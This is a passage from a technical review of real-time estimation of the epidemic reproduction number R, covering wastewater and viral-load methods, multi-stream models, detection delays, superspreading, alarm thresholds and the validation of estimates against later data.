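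They compared each real-time estimate at three plants in the 2023–2024 winter with the estimate made for the same date at the end of the season. The 95% intervals from the latest week contained the later estimate on 97% to 100% of dates for COVID-19 and 87% to 96% for RSV. The early and late estimates were therefore consistent, but a wrong assumption about shedding would affect both in the same way.

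The average error in the latest week's R for COVID-19 was 0.06 to 0.09, roughly half of R's greatest distance from one in a winter when it peaked at 1.14 to 1.19. After three weeks, the error was below 0.04. The team advises against relying on the central estimate until two to three weeks have passed, because people shed virus for a long time after infection, so each sample contains virus from people infected on many different days.

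EpiSewer produced nearly the same curve of R from three days of sampling a week as from five, but sampling only once a week made it hard to see the start of the influenza and RSV seasons.

A new variant can cause the same error in wastewater estimates that a new testing centre causes in case-based ones. If people infected with the new variant shed twice as much virus, its concentration in wastewater rises faster than infections do, and the estimate of R is too high until the variant has replaced the old one. *Comparing wastewater-based and case-based Rt estimates of SARS-CoV-2 transmission in Georgia* (2026) therefore treats wastewater-based R as a signal of relative changes in transmission.

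### Viral loads from a single round of tests

Case counts show growth only when an analyst compares different days. *Estimating epidemiologic dynamics from cross-sectional viral load distributions* (Hay, Kennedy-Shaffer and colleagues, 2021) instead estimates the trend from the amount of virus in samples taken at one time. A person's viral load peaks soon after infection and then declines. In a growing epidemic, many infected people caught the virus recently, so high viral loads are common.

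Suppose, as a simplification, that people test positive for two weeks after infection, with a high viral load in the first week and a low one in the second. If a random survey finds 120 people with high loads and 80 with low ones, then about 1.5 times as many people were infected in the past week as in the week before. Doubling the number of tests would double both groups and leave the ratio at 1.5.

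The method requires knowing how viral load changes after infection, which can differ between variants and between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. The timing of tests also matters. If everyone is tested on the second day of symptoms, viral loads will look similar in growing and shrinking epidemics. If a campaign starts testing contacts before they fall ill, the mix of viral loads will change even if transmission does not.

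*Incorporating temporal distribution of population-level viral load enables real-time estimation* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to COVID-19 in Hong Kong to avoid the delay, typically more than a week, in estimates from case counts. *Generalizing population RT-qPCR cycle threshold values-informed estimation of epidemiological dynamics* (Lin, Hay and colleagues, 2025) used simulated epidemics to examine whether the idea also works for other pathogens and other ways of choosing whom to test.

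### Fitting several streams to one infection curve

Cases, admissions and wastewater all result from the same infections, so one model can try to explain them together:

$$C_t = a_t\sum_k m_k I_{t-k}, \qquad H_t = h\sum_k n_k I_{t-k}, \qquad V_t = s\sum_k v_k I_{t-k}$$

C, H and V are the expected cases, admissions and amount of virus in wastewater. Each equation has its own distribution of delays (m, n and v) and its own factor for how much one infection contributes (a, h and s). The renewal equation links the infections to R.

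In this version, ascertainment can change from day to day, while h and s are constant. If cases double but admissions and wastewater stay level after allowing for the delays, the best explanation is that ascertainment has doubled. If all three factors could change freely, any curve of infections could fit the data, and the estimate of R would come entirely from the prior. The analyst therefore has to decide in advance which stream to trust.

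Irons and Raftery used deaths to estimate the shape of the infection curve and random surveys to estimate its height. From the surveys in Indiana and Ohio, they estimated how undercounting depends on the number of tests, then applied the result to states without such surveys.

*Wastewater-based reproduction rates for epidemic curve reconstruction* (Somerset, Slater and Brown, 2025) is the most informative recent example of correcting for a sudden change in testing. It first estimates R from wastewater alone, then uses that estimate with the case counts to estimate infections and ascertainment. The case counts don't affect the estimate of R, so an unusual week of testing can't distort it.

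Recorded cases in Toronto rose from 4,487 to 15,321 in the week ending 25 December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread. This is a ratio of 3.4, which equals R if the generation interval is one week. Tests rose by 28% that week. Somerset and colleagues estimated an R of 1.86 from wastewater, with a 95% interval of 1.60 to 2.21.

If 1.86 is correct, ascertainment must have risen by more than 80% in a week. The number of tests explains only part of this, since dividing 3.4 by 1.28 still leaves about 2.7. Perhaps the people who got tested that week were much more likely to be infected. But if Omicron infections led to less shedding than earlier ones, the wastewater estimate was too low. The smooth curve the team fitted to the wastewater data may also have flattened the surge. The safest conclusion is that R was well above one and that the raw ratio overstated it.

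The team's other checks provide little evidence about that week. They estimated that 5.75% of Toronto's population had been infected by early March 2021, close to the 5.38% from an antibody survey of Ontario. That supports their estimate of total infections, but the comparison is from nine months before Omicron. Their five-week case forecasts also performed well, but used wastewater data from the weeks they were predicting.

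### When the streams disagree

The French public health agency compared estimates of R from positive tests, emergency department visits and hospital admissions over more than two years. According to *Monitoring the reproductive number of COVID-19 in France*, the three curves had similar shapes. Compared with the test-based estimates, those from emergency visits lagged by three days and those from admissions by six. Once shifted by these lags, both curves had a correlation of 0.92 with the test-based curve.

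The curves disagreed most from mid-July to late September 2020. Infections were rare then, so chance had a large effect, and tracing teams were finding clusters of people without symptoms who would never have gone to hospital. From late 2021, the R estimated from tests had noticeably higher peaks and lower troughs than the other two. Many people were testing themselves before holiday gatherings, while vaccines and milder variants kept more infected people out of hospital.

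The French team concludes that any data strongly correlated with infections can be used to follow trends in R. This is reasonable for large waves, which dominate a correlation over two years, but less so for deciding whether R is above one this week. Two estimates of R can correlate well and still be on opposite sides of one for days at a time.

Studies also disagree about how serious the problem is. *Estimates of regional infectivity of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom* reports that, after the initial peak, different data sources gave similar values of R with no sign of systematic bias. Sherratt and colleagues found persistent differences between sources in much the same epidemic. The size of these differences depends on the places, dates and methods that analysts compare.

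A joint model can hide such disagreements. Suppose cases give an R of 1.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and admissions give 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Weighting the two estimates by precision gives 1.14, with a 95% interval of 1.05 to 1.23. This interval is narrower than either estimate's own, although the two estimates conflict. Sherratt and colleagues recommend publishing the estimates side by side, because the difference can reveal an outbreak in one part of the population. They came to think such differences could have been an early sign of the epidemic in English care homes.

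Sometimes one data stream is unreliable. An antibody survey in Connecticut found that 4.0% of people had been infected by the summer of 2020, while Irons and Raftery's model gave 8.9%. They left the survey out because only 7.8% of those invited took part. This was defensible, but it removed the data that most clearly contradicted their model.

### Signs of a testing change

After a one-off increase in testing, reported cases jump to a new level, estimated R rises for about a generation interval, and cases then return to their previous growth rate. If transmission increases instead, the growth rate stays higher. The two look the same for the first few days, so it helps to know whether a testing centre opened or the testing rules changed that week. If estimated R rises only in the districts where this happened, testing is the likely cause.

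Positivity is most useful alongside the number of tests. If cases and tests rise while positivity falls, wider testing probably accounts for at least part of the rise in cases. If tests and positivity both rise, transmission is probably growing, unless the new tests target known outbreaks. In Toronto, cases per test rose from about 6.5% to 17% in a week, which would be hard to explain without a real surge. Steady positivity doesn't show whether transmission is growing, because more people seek tests when more people are ill.

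A shift towards younger people or milder illness suggests that testing has reached new groups, but it can also mean that the virus has spread to them, as in England. Hospital admissions by age can help show which has happened. If infections among people in their twenties have really doubled, admissions in that age group should eventually rise too, even if they remain rare.

None of these signs reliably reveals a change in reporting delays. To detect one, the analyst needs to know when each patient developed symptoms, was tested and was reported. Gostic and colleagues suggest marking estimates of R as potentially biased for a few weeks after any known change in data collection. They also recommend sentinel surveillance, which applies the same testing rules to a fixed group, such as outpatients who recently developed symptoms. A clinic that tests every such patient will find fewer cases than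 a national testing programme, but a rise in its numbers is much less likely to come from a change in who gets tested.

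## How long a crossing of one takes to detect

When R rises above one, infections start to grow, but at first chance could explain the growth just as well. Even an analyst with perfect data would have to wait until the growth could be distinguished from random variation. Late reports and national averages make the wait longer.

### The probability that R exceeds one

The Cori method produces a gamma posterior for R, and the share of that posterior above one is the probability that the epidemic is growing. Parag and Donnelly (2022), in *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time*, derive a formula for it. With the usual prior, integrating the posterior from one upwards gives

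$$P(R>1) = \sum_{j=0}^{\sum I} \frac{m^j e^{-m}}{j!}, \qquad m = 0.2 + \sum \Lambda$$

where ΣI and ΣΛ are totals over the window. The right-hand side is also the probability that a Poisson count with mean m is no higher than the number of infections in the window. Since m is almost exactly the number of infections to expect at an R of one, the formula measures how surprisingly high the count would be if infections were level.

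In the worked example, 133 people caught the disease on a day when Λ was 113.5. If R were one, a count of 133 or lower would occur about 97% of the time, so the probability that R exceeds one is 97%. The 95% credible interval for that day, 0.99 to 1.39, still includes one because it leaves out 2.5% at each end. An analyst who only wants to know whether the epidemic is growing can leave out the whole 5% at the lower end.

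### How many infections it takes

Analysts use the Fisher information to work out in advance how much data they need for a clear answer. It measures how precisely data can determine a parameter, and is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak, with the sign reversed. When the peak is sharply curved, only a narrow range of parameter values is plausible.

For the Cori method, the log-likelihood is ΣI log R − R ΣΛ, plus terms without R. Its second derivative is −ΣI/R². Replacing ΣI with its expected value, R ΣΛ, and reversing the sign gives a Fisher information of ΣΛ/R. The inverse, R/ΣΛ, is the smallest variance an unbiased estimate of R can have with enough data.

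For 95% one-sided confidence, the estimate has to be at least 1.645 standard deviations from one. Setting 1.645 √(R/ΣΛ) equal to the distance between R and one gives

$$\sum\Lambda = \frac{2.71\,R}{(R-1)^2}$$

| True R | Total Λ needed | Days at 100 infections a day | Days at 2 infections a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 298 | 3.0 | 149 |
| 1.2 | 81 | 0.8 | 41 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 0.2 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 54 | 0.5 | 27 |

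The table gives waits for a constant number of infections a day and a window that contains only days after the change. If R is 1.2 and the generation interval is five days, infections grow by about 3.7% a day. This growth shortens the wait from 41 days to about 25 when infections start at two a day.

With the exact formula, a fall to 0.8 and a rise to 1.2 both need a total Λ of about 68 to confirm. The fall looks easier to confirm under the approximation, which leaves out the gamma posterior's longer upper tail. Even with a total of 68, random variation in the count will prevent confirmation about half the time. Confirming a rise to 1.2 in four epidemics out of five takes a total of about 165.

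### Superspreading

These numbers assume Poisson variation, which would hold if everyone were equally infectious. But many infected people infect nobody, and a few infect dozens. *Effects of individual variation and seasonal vaccination on disease risks* models this by giving each person an infectiousness factor drawn from a gamma distribution. The number of people each person infects then has a variance of R + R²/k instead of R, where k is the dispersion parameter and a smaller k means more superspreading.

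The variance is therefore 1 + R/k times as large as under the Poisson assumption. With a k of 0.1 and an R of 1.2, confirming the rise takes about 13 times as much data. The total Λ needed increases from 81 to about 1,055, which takes 11 days to reach at 100 infections a day. At two a day, it would take well over a year if daily infections did not grow.

A k of 0.1 is realistic for COVID-19. *Superspreading quantified from bursty epidemic trajectories* estimates k at 0.11, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.18. At an R of 1.4, a k in this range means 10% of infected people cause 70% to 87% of all cases.

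Analysts who keep the Poisson assumption will get too many false alarms and will not notice that they need more data. If R is exactly one and k is 0.1, an alarm designed to go off by mistake 5% of the time will go off 31% of the time. Němcová, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with an R of 1.5 in *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number*. The Poisson model's 90% intervals contained the true value 82% of the time when the extra variation was mild, but only 50% of the time when it was strong.

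They then reanalysed outbreaks of influenza in the US military, COVID-19 in Austria and Ebola in Guinea. For Ebola, the Poisson intervals rarely included one, while intervals that allowed for the extra variation often did. This correction takes a few lines of code, so there is little reason to leave it out. But it can make the intervals too wide, as it probably did for influenza, where the model treated differences between weekdays as random variation.

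### Adding up the delays

Suppose R rises overnight from 0.9 to 1.2 in an epidemic like COVID-19 in Italy. Bizzotto, Guzzetta and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing situational awareness through nowcasting of the reproduction number*, measured how long Italian cases took to reach the national database. Half arrived within about 6 days of first symptoms, 70% within 8 days and 90% within 13. The incubation period adds about 5 days, so half of the people infected on a given day would appear in the data after about 11 days.

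| Source of delay | 100 infections a day | 2 infections a day |
|---|---|---|
| Enough infections after the change | 1 day | 41 days |
| Older days in a seven-day window | 3 days | none |
| Infection until half of cases are in the data | 11 days | 11 days |
| Further wait until 70% are in | 2 days | 2 days |
| Total | 17 days | 54 days |

The budget leaves out growth and counts only infections that eventually become recorded cases. At two infections a day, a seven-day window has too few infections to confirm the change. The analyst needs a 41-day window, which is why the second row adds nothing. With a k of 0.1, the total at 100 infections a day rises from 17 days to 24.

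The fourth row applies when the analyst corrects for missing reports with a nowcast. Waiting until 90% of cases have been reported instead adds five days to either total. Italy's official estimates relied on waiting, and described transmission among people who had fallen ill 14 days earlier.

Bizzotto and colleagues compared real-time estimates with later ones for five periods between June 2020 and December 2021 when R stayed above one for more than 15 days. Uncorrected estimates at 90% completeness detected these periods 13 to 30 days late, and detected one of them, a resurgence over the Christmas holidays, the day after it ended. With a nowcast at 70% completeness, the delays were 7 to 17 days, and four of the five were 8 days or less.

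These delays are counted from the day when R by date of first symptoms rose above one, so they leave out the incubation period. They also leave out most of the delay from the smoothing window, because the later estimates used the same smoothing. Without incubation, the reporting rows of the budget add up to 8 days with a nowcast and 13 without, which matches the shortest delays in Italy. The longer delays there show that real changes can be harder to detect than an overnight jump.

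Decisions take time as well. In *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time*, Beregi and Parag (2025) simulated a government that tries to hold COVID-19 infections at a target level, with reports arriving 10.5 days late on average. Infections overshot the target about fivefold when the government reviewed its policy weekly, and about tenfold when it reviewed it every two weeks.

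### Why a rise takes longer to detect than a fall

Parag and Donnelly wanted to know how much of the delay would remain with perfect reporting. They simulated 1,000 epidemics for each of five diseases and gave their estimator, EpiFilter, the correct generation interval and every infection on the day it happened. R crossed one, sometimes gradually and sometimes abruptly.

For each epidemic, they calculated a filtered and a smoothed probability that R was above one. They recorded when each first reached 50% and 95%, and divided the gap between them by the mean generation interval. For falls in R, they did the same with the probability that R was at or below one.

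When R rose above one, the filtered probability lagged by roughly one generation interval, at least 5 to 10 times as long as when R fell below one. The mean generation interval is 6.5 days for COVID-19 and 15.3 days for Ebola, so a rise would go unnoticed for about one week with COVID-19 and two weeks with Ebola, while a fall would show within about one day and three days. The prior favoured values of R above one, which makes a rise easier to detect, so the real delays in detecting a rise may be longer.

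The gap measures how much an analyst would gain from having later data. This is not quite the time since R actually changed, because smoothed estimates can also misdate a change, especially an abrupt one. The comparison is still good evidence that a better estimator would not remove the delay, since EpiFilter was already running under ideal conditions.

Rises in R above one are harder to detect than falls below it because there are usually fewer infections at the time. A rise usually follows a period when R was below one and infections dwindled, so Λ is small. Governments tend to impose restrictions when infections are numerous, so Λ is large when R falls. If R fell from 1.2 to 0.8 at two infections a day, the fall would be about as hard to confirm as a rise. Parag and Donnelly likewise expect no significant delay in detecting a rise at high incidence, provided that the rise affects most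 cases.

Imperfect reporting delays detection more when infections are rising than when they are falling. Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, consider an alarm that goes off when daily cases reach a fixed number. Suppose the health agency records half of all infections, ten days late, and infections double every ten days. Cases reach the alarm level 20 days after infections do, ten because of the late reports and ten because infections have to double again to make up for the missing half. If infections are halving every ten days instead, cases fall below the alarm level on the same day as infections, because missing half of them makes the crossing ten days earlier and the reporting delay makes it ten days later.

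Late and incomplete reports also make estimates of R less reliable. In a growing epidemic, much of the information about R comes from the most recent infections, which are the ones still missing from the data. In simulations of COVID-19, the fraction of Fisher information that remained despite these reporting problems was about a third as large during growth as during decline.

The same researchers simulated a government that chose when to start and end lockdowns by weighing their cost against the cost of infections. Compared with perfect data, realistic reporting delayed the start of a COVID-19 lockdown by two to four weeks and its end by less than a week. For Ebola, it delayed the start by four to five weeks and the end by one to two weeks. The exact numbers depend on the assumed costs, and the model treats the population as evenly mixed.

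### Growth hidden in an average

When a country contains several groups that rarely mix, the national R is an average of the groups' R values, weighted by each group's Λ. Suppose a city has a Λ of 900 and an R of 0.9, and a town has a Λ of 100 and an R of 1.5. The table treats each generation of infections as a single step.

| Generation | Λ in the city | Λ in the town | National R |
|---|---|---|---|
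| Now | 900 | 100 | 0.96 |
| Next | 810 | 150 | 0.99 |
| After that | 729 | 225 | 1.04 |

The national R takes two generations to rise above one, even though infections in the town have been growing throughout. This adds about two weeks to the delays above for COVID-19 and about a month for Ebola. High national incidence does not speed up detection, because the infections in the city hide the growth in the town. Parag and Donnelly give the example of the Alpha variant, which appeared in the UK when COVID-19 infections there were already high.

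Looking only at the town would reveal the growth sooner, but the estimate would be noisier because the town has fewer infections. Checking many towns separately would also create more chances of a false alarm.

### The risk-averse number E

Parag and Obolski (2023), in *Risk averse reproduction numbers improve resurgence detection*, propose a compromise called E. It is also a weighted average, but each group's weight is proportional to its R instead of its Λ:

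$$E = \frac{R_1^2 + R_2^2 + \dots + R_p^2}{R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_p}$$

The weights come from the theory of experimental design. Each group's estimate has a Fisher information of Λ divided by R. Parag and Obolski divide a fixed total Λ among the groups so that the least certain estimate is as certain as possible. This requires every estimate to have the same information, so each group's share is proportional to its R. These shares are the weights. In the example, the town's weight is 1.5/2.4, or 62.5%, and E is 1.28.

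The study estimated R and E for the spread of the Delta variant of COVID-19 in Israel in 2021, using data from the 20 cities with the most cases. E signalled growth 12 days before R when the criterion was a central estimate above one, and 2 days before R when the criterion was 95% confidence that the value was above one. The study also covered COVID-19 in Norway, New Zealand, New York, Illinois and the UK. E signalled growth earlier than R everywhere except in the UK, where the local epidemics rose and fell together. In New York, Illinois and New Zealand, R did not signal growth within the two weeks examined.

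Because E leans towards the highest values, it naturally signals a resurgence sooner, but it was also slower to show that an epidemic was under control. Parag and Obolski chose periods when a local resurgence later spread, so their test cannot show how often E would raise the alarm about one that died out. A fairer comparison would set the thresholds for R and E to give equally many false alarms, then measure which detected resurgences faster.

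Parag, Santillana and colleagues (2026) go further in *The R = 1 threshold can misclassify epidemic stability*, arguing that a national R of one often does not mean the epidemic is stable. If two groups with equal numbers of infections have R values of 0.8 and 1.2, the national R is one and total infections are level. But the growing group soon accounts for more of the infections, so a generation later the national R is 1.04 and the total is rising.

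The strictest alternative is to use the highest R of any group, since a single growing group will eventually make the total grow. This works in a model without randomness, but with real data the highest of many noisy estimates is nearly always above 1. If 20 groups all have an R of exactly 1 and each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will average about 1.19, while E will be about 1.01.

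The researchers simulated two regions whose combined infections stayed level and chose three moments when R was close to one. At one of these moments, infections were stable in both regions, and E agreed with R. At the other two, infections were growing in one region, and forecasts based on E were closer than those based on R to forecasts made separately for each region. The researchers found the same patterns in COVID-19 data from seven provinces of Veneto in Italy. In late August and mid-September 2020, R was about one and E was above one, while in late November both were about one. They found more examples in Texas counties, including periods when E was one and R was below one because infections were falling in a single large county. These cases show that the problem occurs in real epidemics, but they don't establish how common it is.

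An E of one does not rule out local growth. Parag, Santillana and colleagues show that, with two groups, E is one only if both groups have an R of one, but they assume that the two values average one. Without that assumption, E is also one if the values are 1.2 and 0.6. With 20 groups, E would still be about one if one group had an R of 2.7 and the others were at 0.5.

Noise also pushes E upwards, most of all when infections are rare. If only four infections are expected in each of the 20 stable groups during the window, the standard deviation of each group's estimate is 0.5 and E will average about 1.24. E's credible interval would be wide, so an analyst should check it before raising an alarm.

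E also requires counts for each group, and it ignores travel between groups. If nobody knows which groups matter, or the data does not separate them, the national R is still the best available number. Where local counts exist, E is useful for signaling when to check them, which is when it differs from R.

### Choosing an alarm threshold

An agency has to decide how high the probability that R exceeds one must be before it acts. Parag, Lambert and colleagues use a standard result from decision theory. Let F be the extra cost of acting when it is unnecessary, and M the extra cost of failing to act when it is necessary. Acting then has the lower expected cost when the probability that action is necessary is at least

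$$\eta = \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If an agency needs to act whenever R exceeds one, the usual threshold of 95% probability that it does makes sense only if a false alarm does 19 times as much harm as a missed rise. If a missed rise does four times as much harm as a false alarm, the agency should act when that probability reaches 20%.

The next table gives the total Λ needed to detect an R of 1.2 at different thresholds. The last column is for a year in which R stays at exactly one and an analyst checks it every week using only new data.

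| Threshold | False alarm cost relative to a missed rise | Total Λ needed | Days at 2 infections a day | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 times | 14 | 7 | 13 |
| 90% | 9 times | 49 | 25 | 5 |
| 95% | 19 times | 81 | 41 | 3 |
| 99% | 99 times | 162 | 81 | 0 or 1 |

CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* labels an epidemic "growing" when the probability that Rt is above one exceeds 90%, and "likely growing" when it is between 75% and 90%. Readers for whom a late response is worse than a false alarm can act on "likely growing", while others can wait for "growing". Richard, Susswein and colleagues (2024) report in *Detection of Real-Time Changes in Direction of COVID-19 Transmission* that such categories gave an early indication of rising transmission in summer 2024.

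The Italian data shows the trade-off between speed and accuracy. When Bizzotto and colleagues used nowcasts that were only 50% complete, they detected the last two periods of growth 5 and 6 days after they began, instead of 7 and 8. But the estimates also indicated growth from 2 July to 13 August 2020, when there was no sustained growth. For two other periods, the alarm came 4 and 6 days before R rose above one, possibly by chance.

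### Whether to act early

Parag and Donnelly argue that, because a rise is so hard to confirm, governments may have good reason to act on suspicion and accept some false alarms, as Australia and New Zealand did with COVID-19. Waiting for proof does the most harm when the epidemic is growing fast. With a generation interval of five days, infections grow sixfold during a 13-day reporting delay if R is 2, but by only about 60% if R is 1.2.

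The long statistical delays occur when R is close to one and infections are few, which makes them less alarming. At an R of 1.2, infections would go from two a day to about five in the 25 days it takes to confirm the rise. At an R of 2, confirming it takes a total Λ of about 5, which is reached in less than three days. An agency worried about explosive growth therefore gains more from faster reports than from a lower threshold. But if it records only a small share of infections, the true numbers are much higher, and waiting does much more harm.

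A reproduction number above one is also a poor reason by itself for drastic measures. Bizzotto and colleagues note that their definition of an epidemic period does not distinguish moderate from catastrophic growth. A government that closed schools whenever the probability of being above one passed 75% could close them 13 times in a year with no growth, and people might stop complying.

Parag and Donnelly expect better and more varied data to help more than better estimators. Local counts would help reveal growth that an average hides, and wastewater testing can detect infections that clinics miss. More tests alone may not speed up detection. In simulations of measles outbreaks, *Individual and population level uncertainty interact to determine the performance of surveillance systems* found that testing more people had little effect on the detection delay when each system used its best alarm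 threshold.

The cost rule suggests using different thresholds for different measures. Sending extra testing teams to a town does little harm if the alarm is false, so a 50% probability that R is above one, or even a lower one, may justify it, and the test results would help settle the question. Closing the town's schools does far more harm and should require stronger evidence, unless the disease is so deadly or spreads so fast that a two-week delay would be even worse.

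## Checking whether real-time estimates can be trusted

Nobody observes R, even after the epidemic is over, so an estimate of it can't be checked the way a forecast of next week's hospital admissions can. *Fitting the reproduction number from UK coronavirus case data* therefore compares its estimates with the UK government's official ones, and acknowledges that both could be wrong in similar ways. An analyst can also check whether estimates stay about the same as more data arrives, and whether the method estimates R correctly in a simulated epidemic, where the true value is known.

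### Rerunning the method on old data

The analyst saves a copy of the data every day, before the agency updates it. Months later, the analyst runs the method on each copy and compares the results with estimates for the same dates made from the full data. The table shows an invented example.

| Week | First estimate of R | 95% interval | Later estimate | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.86 to 1.02 | 0.97 | +0.03 |
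| 2 | 0.98 | 0.90 to 1.06 | 1.05 | +0.07 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.95 to 1.11 | 1.13 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.02 to 1.18 | 1.15 | +0.05 |
| 5 | 1.14 | 1.06 to 1.22 | 1.12 | −0.02 |

Four of the five 95% intervals contain the later estimate. This share, called the coverage, should be about 95%, but five weeks are far too few to judge it. The revisions average 0.054 in size, or 0.046 if the downward revision is counted as negative, so nearly all of the change is upward. The nowcast is probably adding too few missing cases. In week 2, the revision moved the estimate from below one to above it.

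Using final data in place of the saved copies can make a method look much better than it is. Aygün and colleagues reported in 2026 that software written by an AI system had beaten CDC's combined forecast of COVID-19 hospital admissions by 11%. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) found that the software had used the final admissions data, while CDC's forecasters had only the preliminary numbers. The software did 31% better when the latest preliminary number later changed by more than 25%, but tied with CDC's forecast when it changed by 1% or less. The flaw was in the test, since a revised version of the software later competed in real time and came first for all three diseases it forecast.

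The same rule applies to the method's other inputs. Rerunning January's estimates with delays measured in March makes the test too easy.

CDC compared the trends it published for summer 2024 with later data. On 10 May, New Mexico had reports of 99 emergency visits for COVID-19 in the previous week, down from 130 the week before. CDC nevertheless labelled the epidemic "growing", and late reports eventually raised the count from 99 to 141. Richard and colleagues note that the labels did not give early warning of the September decline but did confirm that it was real. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one wave.

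### Scoring the counts

The final number of cases does become known, so an analyst can score the nowcast behind an estimate of R. The usual building block is the interval score, which *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) applies to forecasts:

$$\text{score} = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times \text{distance outside the interval}$$

Here l and u are the ends of the interval, and α is the probability it leaves out, which is 0.05 for a 95% interval. In the reporting triangle, the nowcast for Thursday was 200 cases with a standard deviation of about 28, which gives a 95% interval of 145 to 255. If the final count is 190, the score is the interval's width, 110. If the final count is 270, it is 15 above the interval, and the score is 110 + 40 × 15, or 710. The weighted interval score combines several such intervals with the error of the central estimate.

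Milando and colleagues report on a September 2024 workshop of researchers and health officials and say there is no agreed way to score estimates of R directly. One idea from the workshop is to use each estimate to forecast infections one generation ahead and then score the forecast.

A good forecast doesn't guarantee a good estimate of R, though, because an error in R can cancel an error in the generation interval. When infections grew by 10% a day, analysts using three different generation intervals estimated R at 1.10, 1.17 and 1.29. All three would forecast 146 infections for the next day, because each multiplies R by a Λ calculated with the same generation interval used to estimate that R. Forecast scores can show that a method reacts too slowly or that its uncertainty intervals are too narrow, but not which of the three R values is right.

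### Eight estimates for Germany

On 27 October 2020, Bavaria's governor, Markus Söder, cited an R of 0.57 for his state, and opposition politicians called for looser restrictions. His figure came from the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research (HZI). The Robert Koch Institute (RKI), Germany's public health agency, reported 0.9 the same day.

*Why are different estimates of the effective reproductive number so different?* (Brockhaus, Wolffram and colleagues, 2023) compared the national estimates of eight teams, including these two. Even in retrospect, pairs of teams differed by 0.15 on average in their estimates for the same day, from 0.03 for the closest pairs to 0.32 for the furthest apart. Since most estimates were between 0.75 and 1.25, the teams often disagreed about whether the epidemic was growing.

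To study revisions, they compared estimates published between October 2020 and July 2021 with the same team's estimates for the same dates, made 70 days after each date. The table shows how often the first 95% interval contained the later estimate. HZI is missing because it published no intervals.

| Team | Method | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| globalrt | Derives R from the growth rate | 100% |
| rtlive | Latent infections, adjusted for number of tests | About 95% |
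| epiforecasts | EpiNow2 | Near 95%, but lower for dates 4 to 14 days back |
| RKI | Nowcast, then Cori method | Nearly 100% from 9 days back, lower for later dates |
| Ilmenau | Cori method, one-day window, no nowcast | 0% at 8 days back, nearly 100% from 14 days |
| ETH Zurich | The Swiss pipeline | 40% to 75% |
| Swiss Data Science Center | Smoothing, then EpiEstim | About 25%, and 10% for dates marked as predicted |

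The intervals from globalrt and rtlive had high coverage, but they were so wide that they nearly always included a reproduction number of one, so they seldom showed whether the epidemic was growing. At the other extreme, Ilmenau's estimates for eight days back changed by 0.31 on average, because its one-day window made each estimate depend entirely on a count that was still incomplete.

More than a third of rtlive's most recent estimates were later revised to the other side of one. Across the teams, such reversals were about half as common when Brockhaus and colleagues ignored those that started or ended between 0.97 and 1.03, so many of them were small changes in an epidemic that was nearly level.

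Smoothing also caused revisions. The models of rtlive and epiforecasts extend the recent trend in R into days with little data, so later revisions tended to raise their estimates if R had been rising and lower them if it had been falling. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reports a similar problem. Its real-time estimates for influenza and respiratory syncytial virus mostly agreed with those from the end of the season, but near the peaks they suggested that activity was still increasing. An average over a whole season can hide such errors, so it is worth scoring the weeks around turning points separately.

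### Where the disagreement came from

Brockhaus and colleagues then reran or adjusted all eight methods, replacing each team's choices with common ones. They aligned the case data first, then the smoothing window and the generation interval, and finally shifted the curves in time to allow for different delays. The differences between pairs of teams shrank to between 0.01 and 0.07. The window and the generation interval had the largest effects, each larger than the estimation method's.

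HZI assumed a mean generation interval of 10.3 days, while the other teams used 3.6 to 7 days. RKI used exactly 4 days. If cases decline at a rate that gives an R of 0.9 with a 4-day interval, the same decline gives an R of 0.9 to the power 10.3/4, or about 0.76, with a 10.3-day interval. The difference in generation intervals may therefore explain a little under half of the gap between the two estimates for Bavaria. The rest presumably came from differences in data, dates and smoothing.

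Some of the final agreement arose because the researchers chose the time shifts that brought each curve closest to a reference curve. In almost all cases, however, these shifts were close to what the teams' stated delays implied. The intervals still differed considerably in width after the alignment. Those from the Cori method were among the narrowest, largely because of its Poisson assumption.

The methods shared a generation interval with a mean of 4 days. It was exponential because globalrt can't use any other shape, but few diseases fit that shape. The methods agreed closely once they shared this assumption, which was probably wrong, so their agreement is not evidence that they found the true R.

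### Why a later estimate is only a partial check

Brockhaus and colleagues call agreement between early and later estimates necessary but not sufficient. A method that gave R as 1.00 every day would never need a revision, and its intervals would always contain the later estimate. HZI's estimates, which effectively averaged over 16 days, also hardly changed after publication, but they were often far from the other teams' estimates.

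The later estimate has more data, but it usually relies on the same generation interval, delays and assumption about testing. A wrong generation interval or a new testing centre therefore distorts both estimates in the same way. Comparing the two mainly tests how well the method handles missing data.

A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. For the 2023–2024 US influenza season, Goldwasser and colleagues found that EpiNow2's real-time 95% intervals contained its own later estimates only 76% of the time, so the intervals were too narrow. ConvRt's intervals contained its later estimates 96% of the time, which is a good sign, but its real-time and later estimates could still both be wrong.

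Simulated epidemics can reveal errors that the two estimates share, because the analyst knows the true R. In one of their simulated influenza seasons, Goldwasser and colleagues checked intervals at six coverage levels from 50% to 95%, which should have contained the true R 74% of the time on average. For the latest week, estimateR's intervals contained it only about 17% of the time.

A simulation tests an estimator only against the problems the analyst includes. The comparison by Gostic and colleagues, for example, used ideal conditions. A more realistic simulation would include late reports and a change in testing, and would give the estimator a slightly wrong generation interval. It should also generate the epidemic with a different model from the one the estimator uses. The analyst can then see which of these problems pushes the estimate to the wrong side of one.

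### Averaging several methods

Milando and colleagues suggest that disagreement between methods could be a reason to combine several into an ensemble. CDC already supports ensembles for forecasts, and the UK published an ensemble estimate of R during the pandemic.

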